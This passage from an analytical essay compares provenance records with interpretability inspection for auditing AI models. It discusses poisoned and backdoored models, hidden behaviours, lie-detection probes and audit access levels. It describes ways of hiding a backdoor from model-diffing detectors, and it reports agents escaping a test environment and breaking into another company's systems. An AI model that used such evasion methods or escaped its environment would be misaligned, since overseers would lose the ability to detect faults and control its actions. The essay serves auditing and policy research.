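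Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a version of this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. An engineer who distrusts a program can take apart the compiled file and, in principle, work out everything it does. Nobody can do that with a model, even one whose weights are public, so Semgrep wants provenance standards and independent auditors. The company sells tools that find security flaws in software, and it would probably gain customers if businesses had to track the components of AI systems as well. But many interpretability researchers also think poorly of current inspection tools. Semgrep concedes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model.

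Semgrep uses one example to argue that a buyer has to trust everything that went into a system, but the example supports inspecting the finished system equally well. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable file, that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it compiled, including new versions of itself. Its own source code was clean. That clean source code is the equivalent of a good provenance record, and a reviewer who relied on it would have missed the backdoor, while someone who took the runnable file apart could have found it.

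Semgrep also cites Anthropic research that found that planting a backdoor in pretraining takes only a small number of poisoned samples, and that this number doesn't grow with the model's size. This is a good reason to care where data came from, but records would have to be very detailed to help. A summary listing the largest sources in a corpus of trillions of tokens would not reveal a few planted pages in one of them.

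### The case for inspection

Records can be false or incomplete, and even accurate ones don't predict behaviour well, as the experiments on insecure code showed. If a record were complete enough for a reader to repeat the training exactly, the reader would have a second copy of the same weights and would still have to find out what they do.

Perfect inspection, on the other hand, would make history irrelevant to questions about behaviour. If $F$ is a fault, then

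$$P(F \mid \text{inspection}, \text{record}) = P(F \mid \text{inspection}).$$

Inspection is nowhere near good enough to replace provenance records. As it improves, the safety case for provenance should weaken, but the legal case should remain as strong because no advance in interpretability will reveal whether a company paid for its data.

### Comparing a model with its parent

Model diffing makes inspection easier, because an auditor who compares a model's internals with its parent's has to explain only what fine-tuning added, not everything the model learned in pretraining. But the auditor has to know the model's lineage to choose which model to compare it with.

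Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model and a fine-tuned version of it. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right).$$

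The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the passages were unrelated to it. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the researchers converted the difference into words and got "culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations as it answered unrelated prompts, the model wrote about baking.

An AI agent then tried to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. Most had learned false facts or bad advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from training data that contained only number sequences. With the activation differences and up to five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. The best agent without the differences identified it for 39 percent, though it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the differences recognised the love of cats without asking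 any questions. An auditor with a perfect copy of that model's training data, but no access to the models, would probably have found nothing.

Minder and colleagues present the result partly as a warning to other researchers, because each test model had learned one narrow thing and the traces look like a form of overfitting. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training passages weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents averaged no higher than 2 on a five-point scale. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Most commercial models have had broad fine-tuning, so an auditor who found no traces in one would learn little about it. To judge how much such a result means, the auditor would need to know what else the developer mixed into the training data.

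The record doesn't have to identify the exact parent. In one test, the agents did about as well comparing the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model as with the chat model it was fine-tuned from. An auditor may not need a record when the base model has open weights, because comparing weights can identify the parent. If the base is closed, its owner has to cooperate.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried diffing on backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a secret trigger appears. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and compared methods that use its weights, activations or output probabilities. The best method, which used the weights, ranked a word describing the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would find it harder to use these rankings, because the researchers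 knew which word to look for and an auditor would not.

An attacker who knew the methods could also evade them. When the researchers penalised the model during training for differing from the base model on ordinary prompts, the activation and output methods, including one from *Diff Mining* (2026), often failed. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight methods, and no method resisted both tricks.

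For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they were false alarms. An outside auditor would need the fine-tuning prompts to build such a control, so access to training data can help clear an innocent developer.

Correctly detecting a behaviour doesn't show whether anyone meant to install it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a comparison that linked signs of censorship on topics sensitive in China to a model's post-training. A Llama 2 pair showed no such signs. The researchers stress that the comparison can't distinguish deliberate censorship from a side effect of training. To prove intent, a regulator would need the training data, the instructions given to the people who wrote it, or internal messages.

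Auditors have weaker options when they have no usable parent model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare models with different designs, but presents it as a first step whose results other methods must confirm. Auditors can compare outputs without the models' weights, but in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods that did this failed to detect that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were women.

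### Using internals to screen training data

Persona vectors let a developer use a model's internals to judge data before training on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. A developer describes a trait, such as malice, and has the model write answers with and without it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains:

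$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

To score a training example with question $x$ and answer $y$, the developer has the model write its own answer $y'$ and computes

$$s(x, y) = v \cdot \left[h(x, y) - h(x, y')\right].$$

A high score means the example would probably push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because an example that resembles what the model already writes will teach it little. A faster version skips the subtraction and uses only $v \cdot h(x, y)$.

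In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples and found that retraining without the highest-scoring ones made the models much less malicious. Training only on the highest-scoring 10 to 20 percent could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset.

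The method was also tested on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of conversations that the faster version of the method rated safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8.

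Neither version is reliable on every kind of data. When the harmful examples were mistakes in school mathematics, the faster version sometimes failed completely, and the other became less reliable than slower methods. The entry "screened with persona vectors" in a provenance record would therefore mean little unless the record also gave the version, the traits and the kind of data. The method also needs the full text of the data, so a regulator could use it on the French company's 38,000 programming solutions but not on a public summary of them.

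Knowing a model's lineage can also save inspectors from starting over with each model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors from early in an OLMo model's pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers failed to extract a persona direction by the standard method but recovered it by transferring one from a related fine-tuned model. An inspector who knows a model's relatives can therefore try persona vectors taken from them.

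### Tracing behaviour back to training data

Data attribution starts from something a model did and looks for the training examples that contributed most to it. The standard tool is the influence function. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour and $L(z)$ is the loss on a training example $z$, the influence of $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how $\phi$ would change if the developer had given $z$ slightly more weight in training, without the cost of retraining the model.

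Influence functions often pick out training examples that share words with the model's answer and miss those that share its meaning. Kowal and colleagues examined a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions picked out data about legal terms and tax relief. When they replaced $\phi$ with the strength of a malice vector, the method picked out data about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery. In this case, an interpretability tool made the training data more informative.

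Their method took nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, while the persona vector method took about a minute. At the slower rate, 10 million examples would take about four and a half months on the same hardware.

Courts should be cautious about estimates of how much particular training examples influenced a model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of language models in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supported their claim. In a copyright case, for example, a developer could try five methods and report the one that gave the plaintiff's novel the least influence. A judge could prevent this by requiring both sides to agree on a method before anyone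 ran it.

An influential training example is also of limited use to an investigator who can't tell where it came from. According to *Traceprop* (2026), existing attribution tools don't connect to data lineage, and existing provenance tools don't provide attribution scores. Someone who traced a fault to 300 examples would still need the dataset's records to find out who wrote those examples and which other models had trained on them.

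### Can records verify that a model is interpretable?

Vonderhaar and colleagues propose verifying interpretability by checking the developers' records, which links the two subjects more directly. Their second experiment is a fairer test of this idea than their linear regression. It uses a small classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income, along with explanations of what would change the prediction, such as more education or longer working hours. The developers must save the data, the cleaning steps, the chosen features and the explanations.

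The requirement to save explanations is limited because a saved explanation shows only that somebody ran an existing explanation method and kept the results. A developer who saved misleading explanations would also pass. The record-keeping was imperfect too, because the software had no proper place for cleaning steps and the researchers had to store them as model parameters. And although an engineer can map how a few inputs affect an income prediction, nobody can do the same for every text a language model might receive.

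The paper therefore supports the modest claim that inspectors need good records to repeat and check each other's work, as with the autoencoder in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. It doesn't support its larger claim to have verified interpretability, at least in the sense of understanding a model's internals.

### Which evidence answers which question?

| Policy question | Best evidence | Limits of the other evidence |
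|---|---|---|
| Copyright: did the developer have permission to use a work? | Licences, receipts and dataset records | Inspection may show that the model learned the work, but not whether the use was lawful |
| Ownership: does one model derive from another? | Weight comparisons, or tests of training order | Similar answers may come from shared data |
| Sanctions: did a listed company make or contribute to the model? | Company and training records | Weights can reveal an open-weight base, but not a company's name |
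| Altered files: is this the model that evaluators approved? | A hash and a signed record | Interpretability helps only if the file has changed and someone needs to know how |
| Hidden behaviour: does the model have a fault that ordinary tests miss? | Inspection and targeted tests, guided by lineage | Records cannot list a trait that nobody has discovered |
| Dangerous capability: could the model help to build a weapon? | Tests of its behaviour, including after someone removes its safeguards | Compute and data allow only a rough guess |

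Provenance records can replace interpretability for questions about copyright and altered files, and can mostly replace it for questions about sanctions. Answering questions about ownership requires access to the model's weights or outputs, but not an understanding of what the model computes. Combining records with interpretability is most necessary for questions about hidden behaviour.

The House committees' proposals fit more than one of these categories. A ban on Chinese models in federal work resembles a sanctions rule, and an agency can enforce it largely from records. But the committees also argue that Chinese models may have faults that ordinary tests miss, and an agency can't confirm or rule out such a fault from a model's country of origin. Congress could pass the ban and still do little about hidden faults in the models agencies continue to use.

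### How lineage changes the meaning of a test

Lineage can help an inspector decide how much to trust a test result. Suppose that a probe detects 80 percent of models with a hidden trait and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of models without it. Let $p$ be the probability, judged from a model's lineage, that it has the trait. After a positive or a negative result, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{trait} \mid +) = \frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.05(1-p)}, \qquad P(\text{trait} \mid -) = \frac{0.2p}{0.2p + 0.95(1-p)}.$$

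| What the lineage suggests (invented figures) | Risk before the test | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known link to a faulty model | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| A teacher model with the trait | 20% | 80% | 5% |

An alarm on the model without a known link is probably false, but worth checking. The same alarm on the student of a faulty teacher would probably justify stopping its release. Even after a negative result, that student has five times the risk that the other model had before testing.

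Lineage is a good guide to which models to test first, but a regulator that tested only models with a suspicious lineage could miss many faulty ones. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 models have a suspicious lineage and a 20 percent risk of having the trait, while the other 9,500 have a 1 percent risk. About 195 models would have the trait, and nearly half of them would have nothing suspicious in their records. If a test detects 80 percent of the models with the trait and wrongly flags 5 percent of those without it, testing the 500 would find 80 faulty models and produce 20 false alarms. Testing the rest would find another 76, but with about 470 false alarms.

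A company that hid its faulty teacher would make its model appear to belong to the 1 percent group instead of the 20 percent group. If the probe then correctly raised an alarm, the regulator would think the alarm had only a 14 percent chance of being right. A false record can lead people to dismiss good evidence from inspection, so regulators should treat an unverified history as unknown rather than clean.

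These calculations assume that the probe's error rates don't depend on lineage:

$$P(+ \mid \text{trait}, \text{lineage}) = P(+ \mid \text{trait}),$$

and likewise for models without the trait. This is a strong assumption. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models. They measured how well each probe separated lies from honest answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When the probes could see only the text of the replies, their scores ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. A probe's error rates on one family of models may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates on another.

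Suppose that, on students of the faulty teacher, the probe detects only 40 percent of traits and falsely flags 15 percent of clean models. A positive result raises the estimated risk from 20 to 40 percent, instead of to 80, and a negative result lowers it only to 15 percent. To estimate the risk correctly, researchers would have to measure the probe's error rates on models from the same lineage, and they would need provenance records to find those models.

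### Audits that use both kinds of evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At each higher level, auditors see more of both the model and its history.

| Level | Evidence about history | Access to the model | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements about training | Queries to several versions, with output probabilities | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
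| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and data, compute records | Some internals, and the model without its safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | All training data, and logs with cryptographic evidence | Full access to the internals of every model | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Full access for several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

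Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company says about its training, so they would probably miss a hidden teacher model. AAL-2 auditors could still miss an undisclosed training run. Comprehensive interpretability research comes in only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult today. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

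Outside investigators often get much less than this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

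Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over different kinds of access. In their lie-detection experiment, a probe trained on 100 conversations with one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than one trained on 3,000 conversations without activations. Deeper layers added very little for most models. A company could therefore share activations from one layer without sharing its weights. But probes for detecting developers who pass off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another also benefited from the layer closest to the input, so the right access depends on the purpose of the audit. The experiments didn't measure how much access a good training record could replace, which a legislator choosing between the two would most want to know.

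### Small models for public study

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to publish a small, distilled version of each frontier model within one to three months of deploying it. This analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The developer would train it on the same data, release its weights under a permissive licence, and describe the data and the training. Outsiders could then inspect the analog's internals and compare what they found with the description, while the frontier model's weights stayed private.

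They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 in computing and hosting, roughly 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. For a model with a trillion parameters, permitted analogs would have 5 to 50 billion parameters, and larger ones would cost more.

The proposal relies on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found a steering vector that suppressed it. They adapted the vector to a Qwen model three times as large and a Llama model six times as large, and the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100 percent to below 5 percent in both. The result is encouraging, but the proposal's analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than their frontier models. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour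 may appear only in the largest models.

A clean analog could give false reassurance. Emergent misalignment was more common in larger models, and subliminal transfer was much weaker in most experiments when the models started from different weights, as the analog would. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's claim that both models had trained on the same data. A developer could hide a problem by training the analog on a cleaner set, so the mandate would work best alongside some way to verify training records.

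Analogs are more useful for developing tools that auditors can then try on the frontier model. The two designs could be combined. Many outside researchers would study the analog, and a few auditors bound by confidentiality rules would check the researchers' findings on the frontier model.

Neither design suits the small companies that make most fine-tuned models. An AAL-1 audit would probably cost far more than the French company spent on training. It would be cheaper for the company to name the base model and give an auditor the weights from before the merge. The auditor could then separately compare the company's fine-tune and the university's with the American base. In the published file, the two sets of changes are mixed together and further altered by rounding from the 4-bit conversion.
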